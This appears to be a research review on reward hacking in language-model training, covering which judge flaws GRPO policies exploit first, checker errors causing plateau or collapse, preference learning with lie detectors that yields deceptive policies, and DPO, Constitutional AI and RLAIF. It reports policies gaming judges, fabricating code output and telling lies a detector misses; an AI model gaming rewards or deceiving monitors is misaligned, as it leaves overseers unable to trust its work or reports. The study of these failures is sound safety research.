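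Policy size also mattered more than in the earlier work. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same KL divergence. When Raychev and colleagues used reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps, a 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320, and the two smallest policies after about 460, near the end of training. The two results don't strictly conflict, because steps and KL divergence are different measures of progress, but training may need to stop sooner for a larger policy.

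### Which flaw the policy exploits first

These curves describe average quality and can't identify the mistake that lowers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether developers can predict before training which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. Their predictor is exposure, the expected number of rewarded flaws in one training step:

$$\text{exposure}=N\,p\,f$$

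$N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is now how often the starting policy produces the flawed pattern, and $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate, or how often it accepts that pattern. The table compares two flaws at $N = 256$.

| | Frequency | Acceptance | Rewarded flaws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 2% | 60% | 3.07 |
| Flaw B | 0.1% | 95% | 0.24 |

An audit of the judge alone would rank B as the greater danger, but A earns reward about 13 times as often.

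Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems that have whole-number answers. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem, and had no KL penalty. The only reward came from an AI judge that compared each answer with a reference. They used seven judges and 14 kinds of flawed answer known to fool such judges, including stray symbols, openings with no solution after them, and bare claims to be correct. They tracked correctness with a rule-based checker that did not affect the reward.

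Only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the original policy matched any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues introduced the patterns through fine-tuning. They used 2,000 examples, mostly the policy's own correct answers, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the set. They rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at every level. This let them vary a pattern's frequency without changing how often a judge accepted it.

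Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered the combinations of four judges, two difficulty levels and the three starting policies. Another nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and the other three used policies with no planted flaws. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when wrong but accepted answers with that pattern rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs.

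| Predictor | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Low accuracy of the judge | – | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, so random guessing scores 0.5. By this measure, on the 24 runs with the first four judges, the false-positive rate alone separated exploited from unexploited patterns nearly as well as exposure did. Exposure was much better at predicting which pattern the policy exploited first. In five of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest frequency nor the highest false-positive rate.

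Average accuracy was a misleading guide to which judge was safe. A judge fine-tuned to check maths answers was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it came from. On hard problems, however, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one, because the fine-tuned judge accepted some of the flawed patterns far more often.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off, and above that level the starting step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. By this formula, flaw A in the example would take off at about step 90 and flaw B at about step 1,200, which is far beyond the length of these runs.

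Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs. Six started from policies with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from either frequency or false-positive rate. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six, and exploitation rose sharply within the predicted period each time. In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern, as a developer might do to patch a known flaw, and exposure predicted correctly in three. In two of these, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and the policy began exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

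The prediction covers only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern later displaced the first, even though its starting exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. Early in training, the judges accepted about a fifth of all answers, so either pattern could gain. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's own rate, and only answers the judge accepts more often can still spread. The second pattern could therefore replace the first if the judge accepted it more often and the policy still produced it.

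### Why hard prompts raise the danger

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven of eight, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. There were twelve pairs of runs in which the two runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

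GRPO's scaling of rewards helps to explain this. In a group of eight answers, of which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer has the advantage

$$\hat{A}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

A sole accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5, while each of six accepted answers has about 0.54. (The 2.5 is slightly below the 2.65 given earlier because this version divides by seven instead of eight to compute the variance.) On a hard problem, a flawed answer is often the only one that the judge accepts, so it gets the full 2.5. Early in training, the judges that policies exploited accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted flawed answer therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard problems.

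Difficulty can change the direction of the update. The judge accepts 60% of answers with flaw A, which is above average when it accepts 20% of all answers and slightly below average when it accepts 64%. Lyu and colleagues built this comparison into a second score, which raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993.

The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. But developers can't just avoid hard prompts, because a policy learns little from problems it nearly always solves.

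### Delay, plateau or collapse

After the policy finds a flaw, the outcome depends on the behaviour the flaw rewards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They added one kind of error at a time to the checker and trained two models for 500 steps. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved in a single attempt.

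| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a stock opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
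| Accepts any answer with a programming keyword | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%. The random errors and the rejected format mostly delayed learning, although random rejections also left OLMo well short of its clean result. When the checker accepted near misses or the opening word, accuracy rose and then plateaued, because nearly every answer earned the reward, leaving the policy nothing more to learn from. With the programming keyword, training collapsed.

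The two word rules differ in what the policy learned along with the word. It put the stock opening in front of otherwise ordinary working, but to use the programming keyword, it wrote code and made up the code's output instead of doing the sum. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference using a trigger's conditional advantage. They score the policy's answers with the exact checker, work out each answer's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average.

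Each of 51 three-word phrases served as the trigger in a separate training run. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training and did no harm. Two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the policy initially used one in 12.8% of answers and the other in 5.9%. The run with the more common phrase ended with 2% of answers correct, and the run with the less common one ended with 89% correct.

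How often a policy produces a flaw can matter even when the checker always accepts it. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the programming keyword during training, and it learned as well as it did with the exact checker. The acceptance rate also matters. When the keyword earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the policy no longer exploited it. This fits the comparison with the group average, because a flaw that works half the time earns less than the average when the policy solves most problems correctly.

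The initial false-positive rate was again a poor predictor of how good the final policy would be. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, leaving only values above the true answer or only values below it. The checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the policy ended up worse, probably because the errors now pushed all the policy's answers in one direction.

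False rejections were much less harmful, even in an extreme case. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but inserted repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at the sums.

Occasional use of the exact checker helped, but how much depended on the flaw. Using it in one step out of ten largely removed the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step. The policy usually kept the trigger in its answers and learned to combine it with correct working.

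These errors were artificial, and the task was narrow. The same three outcomes appeared in a shorter test on a 32-billion-parameter model, so they aren't limited to small models. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also found distinct patterns of damage when 4-billion-parameter models learned to explain the decisions of rule-based programs. One lenient checker lowered true reward in every run, and policies exploited a second checker even more.

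### Mistakes that recur across prompts

A flaw also spreads more easily if the source accepts it on many prompts. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, few enough that they could compute every probability exactly. On each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. This kept the false-positive rate fixed while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

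Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%, and the network solved 97.4% of problems. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, an average of 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong after training, and the network solved 84.0% of problems. The network uses the same parameters for all problems, so when an answer is rejected on one problem, it becomes less likely on the others, and when it is accepted, it becomes more likely.

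The ten runs with a fully shared answer ranged from 2% to 56% wrong, with a median below the starting level. At a higher learning rate, all ten ended well above that level. Sharing had a consistent effect in the settings where training was stable, but whether a flaw grew or shrank in absolute terms depended on the size of the updates. When developers repair a checker, which errors they fix can matter more than how many. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

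### Flaws that nobody planted

The main weakness of the evidence for exposure is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws. Without planted flaws, their policies showed no exploitation in 300 steps. They also tested only one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on patterns they already knew, and a larger policy might find other patterns.

Natural errors don't always start the loop. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the mistakes already present in a suite of unit tests. As noted earlier, it found that training reward rose but accuracy on held-out problems barely changed. Li and colleagues interpret its findings as a sign that the trained model's wrong programs were ones the starting model already wrote.

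In other cases, policies have found flaws unaided. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with an AI judge that could only accept or reject. Five of ten runs on competition maths collapsed, mostly because the policy began to submit empty answers. This behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured more gradual exploitation in medicine and science, without planted flaws. A live AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria on which the policy had just begun to earn credit and asked three stronger judges whether the policy deserved that credit. With a weak live judge, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger live judge, the share stayed between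 15% and 28% and did not rise.

The medical policy trained with the weak judge also did worse on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed similar growth in undeserved credit. The judge's most common mistake was to credit an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policy mostly gained more credit from the same kinds of error.

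## Experiments that vary both reliability and training method

All the policies in the exploitation experiments trained on a live signal. To test whether the same flawed source does less harm when it only labels a fixed dataset, researchers have to vary the training method as well as the source's reliability. Zhang, Zhou and Cai did this with randomly reversed preferences. Cundy and Gleave (2025) did it in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* with a lie detector, whose mistakes follow a pattern that a policy might learn.

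The experiment models the practical problem that inexpensive raters may prefer a plausible lie to an unwelcome truth, while experts who would notice the lie cost too much to check every answer. A developer could use a lie detector to choose which answers the experts review. The policy can then earn approval either by being honest or by telling lies the detector misses.

### The dataset, the detector and the labels

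Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts, a user's question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

The detector was a logistic regression, a simple classifier, applied to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it processed an answer. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples and kept those examples out of all later training. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of truthful answers, the detector caught about 68% of lies. Raising that false alarm rate to 1% increased the share of lies caught to about 91%.

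Simulated raters then labelled the remaining pairs. A truthful answer had a reward of 1, an uncaught lie 2 and a caught lie −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the raters therefore prefer an uncaught lie to a truthful answer 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave report 5% for a caught lie, but their rewards imply 12%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, reports 12%.

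If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the share of labels that favour the lie is

$$s(t)=t\,p_c+(1-t)\,p_u$$

where $p_c$ and $p_u$ are the chances that a caught and an uncaught lie beat the truth. At a detection rate of 70%, this is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 73%, or about 25%. With the corrected figure it is 30%. The last column of the table gives the average reward for a lie, $2-3t$, if the policy's lies are caught as often as those in the dataset.

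| Detection rate | Labels favouring the lie, using 5% | Labels favouring the lie, using 12% | Average reward for a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 43% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 25% | 30% | −0.1 |
| 90% | 12% | 18% | −0.7 |

Telling the truth always earns 1, so lying indiscriminately pays only if the detector catches less than a third of lies.

### What each method learned

For both methods, Cundy and Gleave first trained a reference model to imitate the preferred answers. For DPO, they then trained the policy directly on the labelled pairs. For GRPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to score groups of eight new answers from the policy. They used GPT-4o to classify whether the finished policies' answers were deceptive, and its classifications matched human labels 91% of the time.

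GRPO policies were deceptive in over 85% of their answers when the detection rate was below roughly 70% to 75%, but were mostly honest when it was above 90%. DPO policies became gradually more deceptive as the detection rate fell, but were deceptive in under 25% of answers at realistic rates. In samples of 100 answers each, 93 were deceptive after GRPO with a 57% detection rate, 8 after GRPO with a 95% rate, and 15 after DPO with an 82% rate.

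GRPO policies can't have become deceptive just by copying the labels, because most labels favoured the truthful answer. Lying raised the reward only because the detector missed most of the policies' lies. GRPO could find such lies because it scored the policy's own attempts and reinforced the best ones, whereas DPO had only one fixed pair of answers for each question.

The exact threshold is uncertain. In an appendix, it is around 60% for the standard reward model and around 75% for a stronger one that learned from the reward values instead of the raters' noisy choices. The stronger model imitated the flawed labelling more accurately, which generally made policies more deceptive at a given detection rate. A more accurate reward model is therefore not always safer, because it may reproduce its source's mistakes.

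KL regularisation made a large difference to GRPO near the threshold. At a detection rate of about 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty $\beta$ was below 0.05, and the deception rate fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. At a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. The penalty could promote honesty because the reference model was mostly honest. For DPO, changing $\beta$ had no significant effect, and at about 90% detection the deception rate stayed below 10% even with a very small penalty.

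### How errors pass from labels to a reward model

The detector only helped to label the fixed dataset. During GRPO training, the live signal came from the reward model trained on those labels. A source's flaws can therefore still affect a later online stage when the source is used only for offline labelling. In standard RLHF, developers need to check a labelling source for exploitable mistakes almost as carefully as one they query live.

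*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model to show how a reward model learns an error that many raters share. Suppose the error raises the chance of preferring one of two equally good answers from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits the labels exactly then gives that answer an extra reward of 0.12. Policy training can magnify this difference. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{1.2}$. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the favoured one now has 77% of their combined probability.

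A reward model can learn a pattern only if the dataset contains enough examples of it. Among 60,000 pairs, 18,000 contain an uncaught lie at a detection rate of 70%, but only 6,000 do at 90%. Cundy and Gleave found that the stronger reward model recognised about 55% of uncaught lies when the detection rate was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. The policy's deception rate was about 90% in the first case and 25% in the second. They doubt that the reward model's better recognition alone could explain such a large difference. Live training can produce a difference this large because it keeps reinforcing any kind of answer that scores above the group's average.

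### How far the comparison supports offline training

The experiment used one dataset and raters who followed a fixed formula. Every pair contrasted a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and the labels did not depend on how useful each answer was. The experiment therefore can't show how much quality a developer might lose by choosing DPO over GRPO.

The two methods differed in more than sampling. GRPO used a separate reward model, a small bonus for varied text and 150,000 newly written answers. DPO made two passes through the fixed pairs, with an extra term that rewarded imitating the preferred answers and an adjustment for noisy labels. Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap mainly to GRPO's ability to explore new answers. That is plausible, but a cleaner test would apply the DPO loss to the policy's new answers, with the same reward model as judge. Tang and colleagues used a similar design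 to compare online and offline IPO.

DPO may also have looked safe partly because it hardly changed the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was deceptive in 22% of its answers before any of this training, so a rate just under 25% after DPO is only a small difference. But the rate fell below 10% at high detection rates, so better labels did improve the results of DPO.

The most important limit of Cundy and Gleave's experiments is that they provide little evidence about how DPO behaves when most labels are wrong. By the formula above, most labels favour the truth unless the detection rate is below about 38%. Cundy and Gleave could not reliably set the rate below about 50% to 60%, so they mostly tested DPO on datasets that favoured honesty overall.

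### A follow-up with larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues, who include both researchers from the original study, repeated the online part of the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep every policy's divergence near 0.15. They did not test DPO, so the evidence for a contrast between the two methods still comes from the first study.

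High detection rates again led to mostly honest policies, but deception increased more gradually as detection got worse. After training at a detection rate of 70%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was deceptive in 57.5% of its answers under the original judging instructions and 74% under stricter instructions that also counted misleading omissions. Larger models did better. At a detection rate of 99%, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama policy and 14% from the largest.

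The follow-up supports the idea that the detector's errors reach the policy through the reward model. Lower detection rates went with reward models that scored uncaught lies higher relative to honest answers, and policies trained on those reward models were more deceptive. But Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that these are correlations, which a third factor such as model size could partly explain.

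The labels also affected the policy through the reference model. Judged by the stricter instructions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially gave deceptive answers 30% of the time. This rose to 47% after it was trained to imitate the preferred answers, before any live training. In most groups of runs, the reference model's deception predicted the final policy's deception about as well as the reward model's preference did. A KL penalty therefore protects honesty only if developers also keep flawed labels out of the data used to train the reference model.

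Not every labelling error had this effect. In a cheaper version of the method, the developer rejects every flagged answer without sending it to an expert. Cundy and Gleave estimate that this would avoid 48,600 expert reviews at a detection rate of 80%, but one of their policies became much more deceptive when false alarms were common. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such increase in deception, even with a detector from another dataset that flagged about half of truthful answers. If the detector flags both answers in a pair, their rewards are equal and the label is chosen at random. Such errors are closer to random, which would help explain why they did so little harm.

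A more serious problem is that a detection rate measured on one kind of lie may not hold for another. In the follow-up, the researchers usually had to instruct the models to lie to collect deceptive answers. The detector recognised these lies well, but at its usual threshold it caught only 9% of the lies the 8-billion-parameter model told without instruction and 2% of those the 70-billion-parameter model told. Many of these uninstructed lies were subtle, and some answers revealed almost as much as the truthful ones. Still, if a dataset consisted of such lies and the raters followed the same rule, about 70% of its labels would favour the lie, so neither training method would have an honest majority to learn from.

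### When DPO amplifies a labelling error

Cundy and Gleave observe that DPO's deception rate stayed fairly close to the share of labels that favoured lies. This doesn't hold for DPO in general, because fully optimised DPO exaggerates whatever preference the policy can detect. Suppose a policy can't tell caught lies from uncaught ones and learns only that lies win 30% of comparisons. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal DPO policy divides the odds of lying by about 4,800, so it almost never lies. If the policy can tell them apart, it multiplies the odds of an uncaught lie by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The policies in the experiment had not gone that far in either direction.

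*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows that DPO can amplify an error in fixed labels, without any feedback loop. The researchers ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and an ethnicity, and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain names. When two answers were equally good, an annotator with the average bias would choose the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time. The policy used both kinds equally often before DPO, and used the favoured kind with probability 0.96 afterwards.

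Their remedy gives the annotators' bias its own term in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BA\text{-}DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m+\theta_k\,\Delta\delta\big)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the policy's margin in favour of the labelled winner, as before, and $\theta_k$ is the bias of annotator $k$, which is estimated during training. The difference $\Delta\delta$ is 1 if only the winner has the trait, −1 if only the loser has it, and 0 otherwise. When a bias explains part of a choice, the policy learns less from that choice. The method removed 81% to 95% of the shift in the simulated data. With real annotators who favoured longer answers, it removed about half of the increase in length that DPO caused.

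Developers have to name the trait in advance, and they can't determine from the labels how much of the preference for it is an error. Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons reveal how annotators' biases differ, but not their average. If every annotator favours a trait equally, the labels look the same as they would if the trait made answers better. The same limit applies when a single detector or AI judge labels a whole dataset, because there is no second source to compare it with.

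Live training and DPO can even produce the same result. In *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), better answers in the preference data tended to have an unwanted trait, and both PPO and DPO raised the trait's frequency from 19% to nearly 100%. When only one answer in a pair had the trait, the labels almost always favoured that answer. The lie detector experiment did not test DPO in this situation.

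A reward model's errors can also pass into an offline dataset. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples of answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 after DPO training on pairs that a reward model had labelled. The answers became longer and contained more bold text and paragraphs. These are only individual examples, but they match the formatting preferences the paper attributes to the reward model.

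### How offline training declines on its own

DPO can also make a policy worse even when there is no detector or reward model to exploit. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested three offline losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on a public dataset of summaries. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven strengths of KL regularisation for each. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

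With all three losses, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, much as Gao and colleagues had found for live training against a reward model. When regularisation was weak, most of the largest policies peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other losses and showed little or none with the largest model.

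For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking the labelled pairs was clearly related to the quality of the summaries, so neither was useful as a warning sign. To know when to stop training, developers who use a fixed dataset to avoid live queries therefore still need someone or something to judge a sample of the policy's new answers.

The paper attributes the decline to the problem in the Mbeki example, where DPO can move probability to an answer missing from the dataset. Random errors can cause this by producing contradictory labels. If one label prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the loss is lowest whenever the policy keeps the probabilities of A and B in their original ratio, even if it almost always gives a third answer. In a small experiment with a single labelled pair, training with each of the three losses put substantial probability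 on sequences missing from the data.

Simple features such as length also contributed. Length explained more of the difference between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities in the smaller models. A length penalty changed how quality varied with KL divergence, but it didn't prevent quality from declining.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, found a similar pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a reward model as the gold standard. Under weak regularisation, DPO and several of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. To explain this, they approximate the DPO loss for a policy that is still close to the reference model:

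$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\rho+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\rho^2$$

Here $\rho=h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the gap that DPO is meant to widen. The second term rewards a wider gap, and the third limits it. If the pairs come from the current policy, the third term acts like a KL penalty. On a fixed dataset, it restrains the policy only on the old answers, so it becomes less effective as the policy's answers move away from them.

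Nguyen and colleagues therefore weight each pair according to how much more or less likely the policy has become to write its two answers. Pairs that the policy would no longer write count for less, and training slows as their number grows. On the summarisation task, this version of DPO avoided the decline and reached the highest average win rates without sampling or judging any new answers during training. On Anthropic's preference data, it beat the dataset's preferred answers in 74.0% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 71.1% for ordinary DPO. The weights limit how far the policy drifts from its data, but they can't correct the labels, so any bias the labels share would remain.

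## AI judges as labellers and as live graders

Developers can use the same AI judge to label a fixed set of pairs or to grade the policy's answers as it generates them. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tried three methods that gave the judge an increasingly direct role in training. Their language models were far weaker than today's, so the results are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

### Constitutional AI: labels for a preference model

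Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. Instead, they wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", for a language model to apply.

The researchers began with a model already trained to be helpful and had it answer prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. They then prompted it several times to criticise each answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

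The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt. The judge, another language model, received a multiple-choice question containing both answers and one of 16 principles. Its probabilities for options A and B became the label, so a close call could count as 60 to 40 instead of as a clear win. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a preference model (or reward model) on both. During reinforcement learning, only the preference model scored answers.

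Crowdworkers found the resulting 52-billion-parameter policies more harmless than policies trained on human labels, and only slightly less helpful. The comparison was somewhat biased in favour of the AI labels, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal, whereas the people who made the older human labels had probably preferred evasive ones.

Training for too long still led to overoptimisation. Policies gave overly harsh replies or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles and using 16 instead of one both seemed to help, though Bai and colleagues judged this from reading answers and did not measure it. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the policy's answers became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% reduced the problem. Under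 the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% label implies a reward difference of only 0.41, however confident the judge was.

### Direct RLAIF: a live score for each answer

The general name for this approach is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared it with training on human labels. A large judge, Google's PaLM 2 L, labelled pairs of answers, and a reward model trained on those labels scored answers from a much smaller policy, PaLM 2 XS. For summaries, human evaluators preferred this policy to its starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for a policy trained on human labels. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often.

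Direct RLAIF removes the reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the judge's own probabilities:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

Here $P(i\mid y,x)$ is the probability that the judge gives to rating $i$. If it gives 20% to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is 7.1. Rescaling the score to between −1 and 1 gives a reward of 0.36.

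Lee and colleagues also tested PaLM 2 XS as the judge in both roles. The policy's summaries beat the starting model's 74% of the time when the judge scored them live, and 68% of the time when it instead labelled pairs for a reward model. When the two policies were compared directly, evaluators preferred the one trained on live scores 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some of the judge's information and goes out of date as the policy changes. Their experiment can't separate these causes, and the gap could also reflect the format of the judgements, since the judge gave ratings when scoring live and comparisons when labelling.

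A judge that labels each pair only once can be larger, because training doesn't have to wait for it. PaLM 2 L agreed with human choices on 78.0% of summary pairs, and PaLM 2 XS on 62.7%. Even so, the policy trained with the small judge live did about as well (74%) as the one trained on the large judge's labels (71%), although the researchers didn't compare the two policies directly.

### Online AI feedback: a live comparison at every step

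Online AI feedback is the method from Guo and colleagues described earlier, in which a live judge picks the better of two new answers for each DPO update. The judge reads every pair in both orders and averages its scores to counter any preference for the answer listed first. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss with the parameters that generate the answers treated as constants, so the update ignores how changing them would also change which answers appear.

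Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS as the policy and PaLM 2 L as the judge. Human raters then compared the online policies with policies trained by offline DPO.

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

Raters comparing summaries from four policies chose online DPO's 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%, and the rest were ties. When an automatic judge scored the DPO policies during training, offline DPO's win rate fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

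These results overstate the effect of live judging alone. The offline policies learned from human labels and the online ones from PaLM 2 L's feedback, so the source of feedback changed along with its timing. Tang and colleagues' later comparison avoided this problem by deriving both signals from the same dataset.

A strong judge can also teach a policy abilities that it could have learned more simply. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) examined pipelines in which a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, wrote the fine-tuning examples and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, acted as the judge. Nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning came from this mismatch, and fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers worked better. Guo and colleagues used a large judge and a small policy, so a similar effect may explain some of their gains. It can't explain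 the result of one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, in which the judge and the starting policy were the same model and direct RLAIF still produced a policy whose dialogue answers evaluators preferred 66% of the time.

### Graded scores instead of choices

A choice between two answers doesn't record how much better one is. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, therefore have the judge score several new answers to each prompt. The policy then learns to imitate its own answers, giving answer $y_i$ the weight

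$$w_i=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat{A}_i}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy that wrote the answers, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the answer's score relative to the average, in standard deviations. The coefficient $\alpha$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, and $\beta$ keeps it close to $\pi_t$. A cap prevents very large weights.

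In the helpfulness tests, the best settings were $\alpha+\beta=0.05$ and a cap of 20. Leaving aside the first factor, an answer only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, and one equally far below average gets a weight of 0.05. The method therefore comes close to imitating the better answers and ignoring the rest.

The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each policy's answers to the reference model's. The policy was Qwen2-7B, and the live judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct. RLOO is an online method that, like GRPO, compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt.

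| Method | Feedback | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Length of helpful answers (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed human choices | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 275 |
| Online DPO | Live AI choices | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% | 654 |
| PPO | Live AI scores | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% | 185 |
| RLOO | Live AI scores | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% | 379 |
| Imitating the best of several answers | Live AI scores | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% | 502 |
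| Direct Advantage Regression | Live AI scores | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% | 362 |

Even with live scores, PPO did worse than offline DPO on two of the three tasks, while RLOO did about as well as online DPO. Reinforcement learning on scores had a clearer advantage in efficiency, needing only a fifth to a third as many judgements as the methods that learned from choices.

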